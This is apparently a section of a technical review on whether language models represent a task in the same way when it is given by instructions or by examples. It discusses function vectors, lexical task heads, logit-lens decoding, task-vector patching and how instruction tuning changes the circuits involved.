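Instructions and examples differ in layout as well as in how they convey the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the layout while still using examples. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice in English. An open-ended antonym prompt pairs "hairy" with a blank, while a multiple-choice prompt offers four words and asks for a letter. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, including two with 70 and 72 billion parameters, much larger than the models in most of this research.

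They compared function vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles). For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. Vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with a mean similarity of 0.90 in the larger Llama model. The vector for "antonym, multiple choice" was thus closer to the vector for "plural, multiple choice" than to the one for "antonym, open-ended". The pattern persisted when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word, so the switch from words to letters does not explain it.

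Changing the question format also changed which heads ranked highest. In the larger Llama model, multiple choice shared three of its top ten heads with one open-ended format and four with the other, and six were in neither format's top ten. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared seven of 20 heads in their smaller models, which is about the same proportion, and four of 20 in their larger ones. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and cut-offs differ, but changing the format while keeping the examples can replace about as many of the top heads as switching from examples to instructions.

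This makes it hard to treat the split between instructions and examples as special, since it may be one case of a general sensitivity to format. However, multiple choice is an unusually large change of format because the model has to read the options and compare them, and some of the extra heads probably do this. A fairer benchmark would be a change of layout that requires no new steps, such as replacing "Q:" and "A:" with arrows. The gating experiment also lacks this control.

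Two vectors can specify the same task even if they are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that later layers read the task from a vector's first entry, while the other entries record the format. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) then specify the same task, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.01. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation should show up in the cosine similarity, but it may not if the shared part is small compared with the difference in format.

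Their patching experiment suggests that something like this happens. They took head outputs from multiple-choice prompts and inserted them into open-ended English prompts whose examples no longer showed the relation. The most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Patching in the other direction raised it by at most 0.02. So information from one format can help the model answer in another even where the vectors look unrelated, though not equally in both directions.

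Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation the same way in every format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts to see whether they were more alike when the prompts shared a relation. They then added up the outputs of the heads that scored highest on this test and called the sum a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but few heads were in both groups. The top 20 of each kind had one head in common in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, none in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, four in one Qwen model and one in the other.

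One prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", which the larger Llama model tended to translate. The function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts made the beginnings of French words more likely instead, and the one from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. Concept vectors from the same three formats all raised the probability of "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points.

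However, concept vectors had little effect on bare queries, and patching did not identify the heads they come from as causes of the model's answers. The vectors seem able to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation before the function-vector heads act on it, or that they may be a backup that the model rarely needs. All their prompts conveyed the relation through examples, so it is still unclear whether the instruction "give the antonym" would produce the same concept vector.

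## Is there a task representation that both kinds of prompt share?

Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors come from mostly different attention heads for instructions and for examples. A model could still represent the task in another form that both kinds of prompt share. Yang and colleagues looked for one by translating the outputs of attention heads into words. They found heads whose outputs name the task, and most of these heads did so whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

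### Reading a head's output as words

The translation relies on a tool called the logit lens, which compares a vector from the middle of the network with each token's output vector, as the model itself does with the final residual stream. If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $w_t$ is the output vector of token $t$, the token's score is

$$s_t = w_t^\top a_h$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Suppose a head's output is (2, 0, 1), and the output vectors for "cities" and "Tokyo" are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). "Cities" scores 3 and "Tokyo" scores 1, so we decode the head's output as "cities".

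This is a reasonable way to read a head, because its output is added to the residual stream, which the model eventually converts into token predictions. But training does not require intermediate vectors to be readable this way, and sometimes they aren't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two older open models, BLOOM and GPT Neo.

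Yang and colleagues used the lens to define two kinds of head. The output of a lexical task head decodes to a description of the task, such as "cities" for naming capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. The output of a retrieval head decodes to the answer, such as "Tokyo". Their hypothesis is that lexical task heads supply the task and retrieval heads use it to pick out the right fact about Japan. These are some of the top words for one lexical task head, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

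| Prompt | Top words |
|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| The country where Band-e Amir National Park is located is | countries, nations |
| Four Azerbaijani national parks, three of them paired with "Azerbaijan" | countries, and fragments such as "avel" |

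The study covers 13 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, though most of the detailed results come from this model. The 17 main tasks have short answers. They include naming capitals, currencies and the makers of products, giving antonyms and synonyms, translating words, and naming the next item in a sequence.

### How many of the heads do both prompts use?

For each task, Yang and colleagues identified the lexical task heads separately for the two kinds of prompt:

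1. Write a list of words that describe the task. For capitals, the list consists of "city", "capital" and their variants.
2. Run the model on a prompt and decode each head's output at the last token. A head passes on that prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on the list.
3. Keep the heads that pass on at least 10% of the prompts of that kind, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

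On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unrelated tasks often had different heads, while similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, had many in common. The two kinds of prompt also shared retrieval heads, which the researchers defined by the same rule but with the correct answer in place of the word list. This overlap is less informative because both prompts require the same fact.

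Chance cannot explain the 73%. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so ten random tokens would include one from a list of 20 in about 0.16% of prompts, far below the 10% threshold. Even if a tenth of all heads qualified under each kind of prompt, two random sets of that size would share only about a tenth of their heads.

The exact figure is harder to interpret. A head that decodes to "city" on 12% of instruction prompts and 95% of example prompts counts as shared, although it behaves very differently in the two cases. The paper also gives no formula for the percentage, and different formulas could produce very different results. If 100 heads qualified with instructions, 50 with examples and 40 with both, the overlap would be 80% of the smaller set but only 36% of the heads that qualified with either.

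Yang and colleagues call their thresholds heuristic and varied each of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Stricter thresholds necessarily gave fewer heads and looser ones more. A more useful test would be whether the overlap stays near 73%, which the analysis doesn't show. More reassuringly, when the researchers used new word lists written by GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta, they found a similar number of heads in similar places. The paper shows the overlap as heatmaps for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but gives an average only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

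When the prompt is an instruction, some heads probably copy from it, but copying cannot explain all of the heads' outputs. "The capital city of Japan is" contains the word "city", so a head could output "cities" by copying. With "The antonym of push is", two heads have outputs that decode to "Ant" and "ant", which look like pieces of the word "antonym". But another head's output for that prompt decodes to "opposite" and "reverse", which are not in the prompt, and it decodes to much the same words when the prompt gives examples of antonyms. The example prompt with London and Seoul does not contain the word "city", yet the output of the head in the table still decodes to "cities", so the model must have inferred from the pairs that the answer should be a city.

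Even where copying occurs, the two kinds of prompt could still lead to a shared representation. The model would reach "cities" by copying in one case and by inference in the other, and later layers would receive the same signal. This fits the paper's account, in which the model probably detects the task differently for the two kinds of prompt.

### Does the shared signal cause the answer?

A head's output could read as "cities" without affecting what the model does. To test this, Yang and colleagues averaged the lexical task heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the averages by a factor, and patched them into a bare query such as "Japan:". In symbols, the patched model's answer is

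$$y = f\left(\tilde p \;\middle|\; a_h := \alpha\,\bar a_h^{\,s} \text{ for every } h \in L\right)$$

where $\tilde p$ is the bare query, $L$ is the set of lexical task heads, $\bar a_h^{\,s}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts from source $s$, and $\alpha$ is the factor. The heads and the queries stayed the same throughout. Only the source changed, between example prompts, several wordings of the instruction, and prompts for a related task such as "The currency used in Japan is".

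Head outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from the related task did not, even though the two tasks have some of these heads in common. This control shows that making the heads more active is not enough to raise accuracy. It also makes the result stronger evidence than the overlap figure, because the two kinds of prompt share both the heads and what those heads output.

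The patched heads recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task. Yang and colleagues conclude that lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism, and more important for some tasks than for others. The higher figures may overstate the heads' normal contribution because the experiment amplifies their outputs. Patching into a bare query also tests only whether the heads are sufficient, so they might not be necessary when the model has a full prompt. An ablation would test that, but the paper does not include one.

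Another missing control is to patch an equal number of heads, from the same layers, whose outputs don't read as words. This would show whether the readable heads are special, since a large group of heads from the middle and later layers might transfer the task whether or not their outputs are readable. If the unreadable heads worked as well, and equally well from both kinds of prompt, the case for a shared representation would be stronger, but the case for a specifically lexical one would be weaker.

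It is also unclear how much of the task these heads specify. "Cities" gives the kind of answer but not the relation, since it fits both "name the largest city" and "name the capital". The currency control does not separate these two tasks, because a currency is a different kind of answer. A better control would patch in outputs from prompts like "The largest city in Turkey is", then check whether a bare "Turkey:" yields Istanbul instead of Ankara.

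This concern applies to eight of the 17 tasks, where the word list consists mainly of names for the kind of answer, such as "company", "country" or "instrument". But in tasks such as antonyms, synonyms and the past tense, words like "opposite" and "past" describe the relation. If the shared heads mostly convey the kind of answer, instructions and examples could still differ in how they convey the relation.

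### Weak signals and wrong answers

Yang and colleagues investigated why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonyms can vary by a factor of four depending on how the prompt presents the task. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that led to wrong ones, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the size of their outputs.

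These are correlations, and something else could cause both changes. For example, an obscure product might both weaken the task signal and be hard to recall. To test for causation, the researchers took failed prompts and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with amplified averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. As the signal grew, more retrieval heads decoded to the right answer, and each added more to that answer's score, as we would expect if lexical task heads guide retrieval. We should be cautious about the size of the improvement, though. Every prompt in this test started with a wrong answer, so any disturbance that changed answers could raise accuracy but not lower it. The experiment with the related task is better evidence that the content of the signal matters.

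Some failures seem to come from a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the maker, "Dodge". Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its maker and its country. Prompts with this misleading pair activated fewer heads for naming makers and more heads for naming countries.

A second test used lists of two numbers. Given "[2,5] → 2, [3,4] → 4", the model chose the even number 94% of the time. When the researchers changed the second example to "[4,3] → 4", so that both examples also fit "choose the first number", accuracy fell to zero. The heads they counted as representing "even" had outputs such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which may just describe a list of two numbers. That doesn't explain why the ambiguous prompts activated fewer of these heads, but it shows how much the result depends on which words are counted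 as representing "even".

Yang and colleagues also tried harder tasks. For questions that combine two facts, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, activating the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of performance. In a coding test with 164 problems, moderately amplifying the "Python" heads made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but amplifying them too much made it repeat the word "Python". In the examples they print, the steered model first writes the new language's name in a comment, then continues in that language. The heads may therefore work here by getting the model to write "Python", which then serves as the instruction. These tests suggest that lexical task heads matter beyond one-word answers, but the coding test does not compare instructions with examples.

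### Task vectors that cannot be read

The logit lens finds only task representations that resemble words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows that a vector can effectively change a model's task without being readable this way. Nadaf built function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average residual stream at the last token of prompts with 15 correct examples, minus the average for prompts with none. Even vectors that produced over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task, depending on the model.

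Nadaf also applied the lens to the model's ordinary activity on queries without examples. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, a function vector could steer the model even though the lens almost never revealed the right answer at any layer. For capitals, the gap was largest in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy but the right answer appeared in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time. In five of the ten combinations, a small neural network trained on the same activity could recover the answer, so the activity contained it in a form the lens could not decode.

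This does not contradict the finding of lexical task heads, partly because Nadaf searched for answers, not task names, so a vector that decoded to "capital" would have counted as unreadable. The one partial exception, the vector for giving a word's first letter, resembles a lexical task head. In the base Llama model, it decoded mostly to single letters, though not the correct ones, so it indicated the kind of answer.

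Nadaf's method of building the vectors may also have removed the words from them. Every prompt named the task, even those without examples, as in "The capital of Japan is". If that wording alone makes some heads produce a signal for "cities", the signal is present in both averages, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels it. The remainder is what examples add to a prompt that already names the task. If instructions and examples share a lexical signal, this remainder should be hard to read, and Nadaf found that it was.

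The study shows that the logit lens can miss much of what represents a task, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The 73% overlap therefore describes only the heads that are readable with the logit lens. The other heads could overlap much less, as the function-vector heads do.

### The same vector from instructions and examples?

Luo and colleagues compared whole internal states instead of single heads. They took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, without subtracting anything, and called it a task vector. They patched this vector into the same layer while the model processed an image with no task specified. For example, a vector from text examples such as "Greece: Athens" should make the model name a capital when shown a picture of a flag.

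The tests with examples used three vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, LLaVA-v1.5, Mantis-Fuyu and Idefics2. In Idefics2, patching in a vector from five text examples gave 51% accuracy across six tasks, compared with 18% when the examples appeared in the prompt before the image. The tests with instructions used only Idefics2. A vector from an instruction did about as well as one from five examples when scoring ignored capitalisation. With case-sensitive scoring, the instruction vector reached 39%, compared with 51% for the example vector.

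The two kinds of vector also decode to similar words. These are some of the top words for each task:

| Task | Vector from text examples | Vector from an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | headquarters, cities, city | city, cities, headquarters |
| Country to currency | currency, dollar | no clear words |
| Animal to Latin name | species, genus | species, genus |
| Animal to its young | pup, babies, baby | baby, babies |
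| Food to colour | yellow, pink, green | colors, color, colour |
| Food to flavour | flavor, taste, mild | taste, flavor, food |

The instruction for capitals contains the word "city", so finding "city" in its vector is unsurprising. "Headquarters" is stronger evidence of a shared representation, because it appears in both vectors even though it is an odd word for a capital and neither prompt probably contained it. The vectors for food colours differ more. The one from examples produced the names of particular colours, which are possible answers, while the one from the instruction produced the word for the category.

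These vectors can be read as words and Nadaf's cannot, which fits the idea that subtraction removes the words. The layers also differ, since Luo and colleagues read their example vectors at layer 18 of 32, while Nadaf's vectors often worked best much earlier, where the logit lens is less reliable. In Idefics2, the last token of an example prompt, a punctuation mark, decoded to something like itself for roughly the first half of the layers, then to words for the task, and to the answer only in the last tenth. That order matches the sequence from lexical task heads to retrieval heads.

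Luo and colleagues conclude that the model maps instructions and examples to similar task vectors. There is good evidence that the later layers can use either vector to perform the task, but less direct evidence that the vectors are similar. Their plot of vectors grouped by task includes text and image examples but not instructions. They report cosine similarities of 0.89 and 0.95 between each vision-language model and the language model it came from, but none between instructions and examples. Any such figure would need a baseline, because vectors for mismatched tasks had an average similarity of 0.58. Vectors that look quite different can also carry some of the same information, as Opiełka and colleagues found when they varied the question format.

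### Different effects on the input

Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that instructions and examples work through distinct mechanisms. They studied the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on text classification, mainly with sentences that express joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. They also tested soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that training adjusts directly and need not correspond to words.

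Their main measure is manifold capacity. The model's internal vectors for all the joyful sentences form a cloud of points, as do those for the sad ones, and capacity measures how easily a flat boundary can separate each cloud from the rest. To estimate it, the researchers projected the points at random into fewer and fewer dimensions and found roughly where separation starts to fail. If there are $P$ categories and this happens at $D^*$ dimensions, the capacity is

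$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

With five categories, a model that needs ten dimensions has a capacity of 0.5, and one that needs five has a capacity of 1. A higher capacity means the categories are easier to tell apart, whether or not the model outputs the right label.

Kirsanov and colleagues measured capacity across the tokens of the sentence being classified and at the last token of the prompt. Across the sentence tokens, examples made the categories much easier to separate in the early and middle layers, while instructions had little effect. At the last token, both increased capacity, examples more than instructions. Soft prompts hardly changed the sentence tokens in the earlier layers. At the last token, they took effect in later layers than instructions or examples did, and produced a final capacity between theirs.

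Higher capacity did not always bring higher accuracy. The model was more accurate with the instruction than with up to five examples, even though a few examples already gave a higher capacity at the last token. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the choice of examples, but capacity barely changed. The model often failed to produce the right label even though it had separated the categories.

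The effect on the sentence tokens probably has little to do with inferring the task, because it was almost the same when the examples had the wrong labels, or letters in place of labels. Examples for another task, such as classifying sentences by topic, also made the emotions easier to separate, though by less. Reading several similar sentences seems to help the model process the next one, and an instruction contains no such sentences. A fairer comparison would put unlabelled sentences before the instruction. If capacity then rose as much as it does with examples, the difference between the two kinds of prompt would come from the extra text rather than from how they specify the task.

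These results are compatible with a shared task representation, because capacity depends mostly on how the model's activity varies from one input to another. Yang and colleagues instead averaged over many queries to isolate the activity that stays constant for a given task. Adding the same task vector to every point would move all the clouds together without changing the distances between them, though it could change the capacity somewhat, since the boundaries have to pass through the origin. A model could produce the same signal for "classify the emotion" after an instruction and after examples, and still separate the emotions better after examples.

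## What does instruction tuning add to a model that already learns from examples?

Instruction tuning might make a model better at following instructions in either of two ways. Under the new-route hypothesis, it builds components that work out the task from an instruction without using the machinery for learning from examples. Under the access hypothesis, it lets instructions trigger that existing machinery, so that "Map a country to its capital" starts the same process as "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris".

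The access hypothesis predicts that instructions and examples will share more components after tuning than before. The new-route hypothesis does not require this increase, and predicts that a tuned model will handle instructions with components that its base version hardly used for them.

### Tuning as implicit in-context learning

The access hypothesis owes much to Lu and colleagues, who asked in a 2024 paper whether the surprising abilities of large models were just in-context learning. They proposed that a tuned model solves a task by implicit in-context learning, with the instruction taking the place of examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, it reports, the models did little better than guessing on all but two, one of memory and one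 of grammar.

Lu and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning does not produce genuine reasoning. That conclusion is now out of date. Berti and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3, which beat human experts on PhD-level science questions. The proposal about mechanism could still be right, because a model could reason well and still get its abilities from the mechanism it uses to learn from examples.

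Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* that examples in a prompt change a model's activity as if it had trained on them. They asked Llama-2-7B for the sentiment of a review under three conditions: with no example, with one worked example in the prompt, and after training on that example, with none in the prompt. They then compared the final layer's activity at the last token. The activity was very similar whether the model had seen the example in the prompt or trained on it (about 0.9, where 1 is identical), and in both cases it differed from the activity with neither the example nor the training.

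This is weak evidence for a shared process, because two models about to answer "Positive" will look alike at that point however they reached the answer. The similarity was much lower in the middle layers, where a model is more likely to be working out the task. The final similarity also stayed high when the example was an English-to-Czech translation, which is unrelated to sentiment. In the 13-billion-parameter version, even the activity with no example resembled the other two. Training on one example is also very different from ordinary instruction tuning, which covers many tasks.

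### Similar abilities

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared what tuned and base models can do. (Bigoulaeva also led the later study that traced instructions from a full stop.) They tuned 90 models, all versions of Llama 2 or Mistral with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the tuned models had to manage without examples, while the base models received them. These are some of the scores for Llama-2-13B, in per cent:

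| Task | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 1 | 58 | 51 |
| Social situations (chance: 33) | 37 | 64 | 61 |
| Choosing a story's ending (chance: 50) | 51 | 82 | 82 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (chance: 14) | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (chance: 33) | 32 | 42 | 74 |

Across 21 tasks, the tuned model's scores correlated significantly with those of the base model given examples. The task in the last row is an exception, but it was in the tuning data. Of six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned model solved none that the base model could not solve with examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning extends a base model's abilities without adding fundamentally new ones.

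That conclusion is about limits, and models can have similar limits without sharing a mechanism. The tuned and base versions share the same pretraining, so if neither has learned the capital of Burkina Faso, both will fail to name it, whether they use one mechanism for the task or two. The same applies to arithmetic that both do poorly. Mistakes about which task the user wants, such as giving Turkey's largest city, Istanbul, instead of its capital, would be more informative than overall scores, because a model can make them even when it has learned the capital.

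In another experiment, they trained a model to write its own examples of a task before answering, then gave those examples to the base model. The base model's score on the maths problems rose from 1% to 52%, close to its score with real examples. So a tuned model can turn a request into examples that the base model can learn from, and the access hypothesis says that something like this happens internally. The method worked less well for story endings, where the base model reached only 63%, compared with 82% for the ordinary tuned model. If the ordinary tuned model does something similar internally, it does it better than the other model did in writing.

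### How little training it takes

Both hypotheses assume that tuning teaches the model something substantial. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave reasons to doubt this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions deleted, so the training contained no information about which response goes with which instruction. In comparisons judged by a language model, the resulting model beat a normally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model, without this training, won 2% of the time.

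Narrow training also worked, though less well. A model trained only to write poems won 23% of its comparisons, and one trained only on maths problems won 24%. When asked how US states got their names, the poetry model answered in ordinary prose. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which responded to almost everything with chess.

In the most extreme version, Hewitt and colleagues did no training and instead adjusted the base model's output probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as its response grew longer, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 specific tokens. The adjusted model won 24% of comparisons. Since the rules changed nothing inside the network, it must already have been able to get from the instruction to a sensible answer.

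They also found that the base version of Llama-2-7B gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the tuned version. This test is fairly easy, because a recipe for tiramisu matches a request for tiramisu by topic alone. But the result fits the idea that base models can often identify a suitable response but are more likely to continue the text in some other way, for instance with another request.

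This may be because developers had already put instructions into the pretraining data, a practice Hewitt and colleagues say is becoming common. However, they found much the same pattern in an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included any instructions.

These results make it unlikely that tuning builds the whole mechanism for following instructions from scratch. They give only limited support to the access hypothesis, because the mechanism already present in the base model may not be the one it uses to learn from examples. The base model could have learned from ordinary text to respond to requests through a separate mechanism, which tuning could then make more reliable.

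The accuracies Davidson and colleagues report for their word tasks are consistent with this possibility. The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 82% with written instructions and 73% with ten examples. Tuning raised its score with instructions to only 84%. The four Llama base models they tested scored 55% to 77% with instructions, and tuning added 8 to 19 percentage points. These scores are for the best instructions for each model, and tuning would probably help more with less carefully worded ones.

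### What changes inside the model

OLMo-2-7B is useful for studying tuning because its developers released it at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning (training on good responses), after preference training (learning to favour the better of two responses), and after a final round of reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues made function vectors from examples and from instructions at each stage. The example vectors worked at every stage. The instruction vectors worked less well in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, and changed little after reinforcement learning.

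Tuning may have improved the vectors by concentrating the task signal in fewer heads, or by making it less dependent on the rest of the prompt, so that a single vector could carry more of it. The improvement cannot mean that the model had only just learned to follow written instructions, because its accuracy with them hardly changed over the same period.

The researchers then took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In OLMo-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy almost to the level the vectors achieved in the tuned versions. The later layers of these base models could therefore already use the signal, and tuning had improved the earlier step of producing it. In the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy, so the finding may not be general.

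The transfer result is consistent with the access hypothesis for the later layers, but the evidence about heads fits it less well. Instructions and examples shared the same number of top heads before and after tuning, whereas we would expect more sharing after tuning if the access hypothesis were right. In the base models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples, but after tuning they were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning creates an "alternative task inference mechanism".

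Their causal scores allow another check. The first two rows below give the average scores on instruction prompts, in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top heads for instructions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Top heads for examples | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 50% | 37% | 33% | 28% |

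After tuning, the example heads contributed more to instruction following, as the access hypothesis predicts. But the instruction heads' contribution grew even more, so the relative contribution of the example heads fell. This favours the new-route hypothesis, but only weakly, because the researchers selected the top heads separately for each version of each model, and the heads selected can easily change with the selection method.

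### Old heads and new heads

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared an entire circuit before and after instruction tuning in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They gave each model a false statement, then the same statement with its last word missing: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can follow the prompt and answer "basketball", or use its stored knowledge and answer "soccer". Base models followed the prompt 65% to 87% of the time, and tuned models only 22% to 37%.

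Tuning could have caused this by rewiring the circuit, so that different heads make the choice, or by gating it, so that the same heads act with different strengths. To test this, the researchers listed the ten heads that pushed hardest towards each answer in each version. They measured overlap as Hanna and colleagues did, dividing the number of heads the lists share by the number of different heads across both. Two lists of ten that share nine heads contain 11 different heads, so their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap between base and tuned versions was 0.60 in Qwen, 0.74 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma. The connections between components overlapped less, from 0.39 to 0.61.

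Three further methods supported gating. Only two or three heads in each family switched from favouring one answer to favouring the other. Path patching, which replaces activity along particular connections, ranked the heads in much the same order. When the researchers suppressed the five heads that most favoured the prompt, base models followed it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, and tuned models 10 to 34 points less often. Suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

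Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates this circuit. Their rule makes this conclusion easier to reach because it distinguishes gating from rewiring only by the overlap of heads, however much the connections change. Qwen's overlap of 0.60 was also right at the threshold they had set for gating. Even so, the ablations are good evidence that both versions of the model rely heavily on the same heads.

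These results are only indirect evidence about instruction following. None of the prompts contained an instruction, and the tuned models received plain text without their usual chat layout, so any new mechanism for reading instructions would have been little used. Most of the circuit's heads were also in the upper half of the network, whereas earlier work by Wu and colleagues, which the study cites, found that instruction tuning mainly changes the lower and middle layers. Tuning could therefore have added a new mechanism in lower layers without changing this circuit.

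For models trained to reason at length, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report what looks like the opposite result. When a model had trained on another model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the attention heads in its original circuit for competition maths stayed active, and many new ones joined them. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also added many heads, most of which remained until the end of training. Reinforcement learning in a related Qwen model added only a few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. (A "new" head here is one that has joined the circuit. The architecture fixes the number of heads in the model.)

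The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the conflict circuit, seven to nine of the top ten heads in each list remained in the top ten after tuning, which is not far from two-thirds. Each list was limited to ten heads, so the comparison could not have detected a circuit that kept its old heads and gained others.

There are also reasons to doubt how much the new heads matter. Park and colleagues traced the original circuit on answers in the original model's style and the later circuit on answers in the reasoning model's style, so some of the new heads may reflect the difference in style. When they switched off a handful of new heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its score on a 30-problem maths competition fell from 30% to 27%, a difference of one problem. The same kind of ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40% to 53%.

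### Which hypothesis does each result favour?

| Result | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| Examples and training on them lead to similar final activity (Duan and colleagues) | Access, very weakly |
| Tuned models and base models given examples solve similar tasks (Bigoulaeva and colleagues) | Neither |
| Base models follow instructions after minimal changes (Hewitt and colleagues) | Neither: a route exists before tuning, but it may not be the one for examples |
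| Instruction vectors improve during tuning (Davidson and colleagues) | Neither |
| Vectors from tuned models steer some base models (Davidson and colleagues) | Access, for the later layers |
| Instructions and examples share no more heads after tuning (Davidson and colleagues) | New route, for working out the task |
| The heads that settle conflicts survive tuning (Pandere and colleagues) | Access, weakly |
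| New heads join the circuit in reasoning training (Park and colleagues) | New route, weakly |

The two hypotheses may each be right about a different part of the network. Tuning seems to change how a model turns the words of an instruction into a signal for the task, while the later layers use that signal much as they could before. It is less clear whether tuning creates this earlier process or strengthens one the base model already had.

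Nam and colleagues applied their gating method to instructions and examples only in a tuned model. Using it on a base model as well could help settle this question. Researchers could fit one mask that stops example prompts from working in a base model and another that does the same in its tuned version, then compare how much each mask impairs instruction following. If tuning works by letting instructions use the mechanisms that process examples, the impairment should be greater in the tuned model.

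## Why do the studies reach different answers?

The three main studies disagree even where they examine the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared four of their top 20 heads, or 20%, while Yang and colleagues put the shared fraction at 73%. Of the 17 tasks used to calculate the 73% figure, 14 were among the 50 used to calculate the 20% figure. Nam and colleagues could switch off either instruction following or in-context learning on some tasks. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which Davidson and colleagues also compared heads. Differences between models and tasks therefore explain little of the disagreement. Most of it probably comes from how each study decides which heads matter.

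### Three ways to pick out a head

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a head counts | Restoring its average output in an uninformative prompt makes the right answer more likely | Its output decodes to a word for the task | Turning it down helps to break one kind of prompt while preserving the other |
| Where in the prompt | Last token | Last token | Every token |
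| Which tasks | One list for all tasks | A separate list for each task | One mask, fitted on five tasks and tested on a sixth |

Restoring a head's average output favours heads that carry the task. It tends to miss heads that retrieve the answer, because averaging over many countries mixes Cairo, Tokyo and Paris together. Looking for task words also misses retrieval heads, along with any head that processes the prompt without producing task words. Neither method finds every head that a kind of prompt uses.

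The mask scales a head's output at every token, so it can turn off a head that processes "Tokyo" and "Paris" long before the final colon. The other two methods would miss that head unless it also acted at the last token. An instruction prompt doesn't require the model to compare example pairs, so we should expect the mask to be better than the other methods at finding differences between the two kinds of prompt.

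Using one list of heads for all tasks also affects a comparison by Yang and colleagues. They report that lexical task heads are largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads, but they chose those 20 for their average effect across tasks. A head that only helps name capitals would score low on that average, however large its effect on that task. Some of the separation between the two types of head may therefore come from the averaging.

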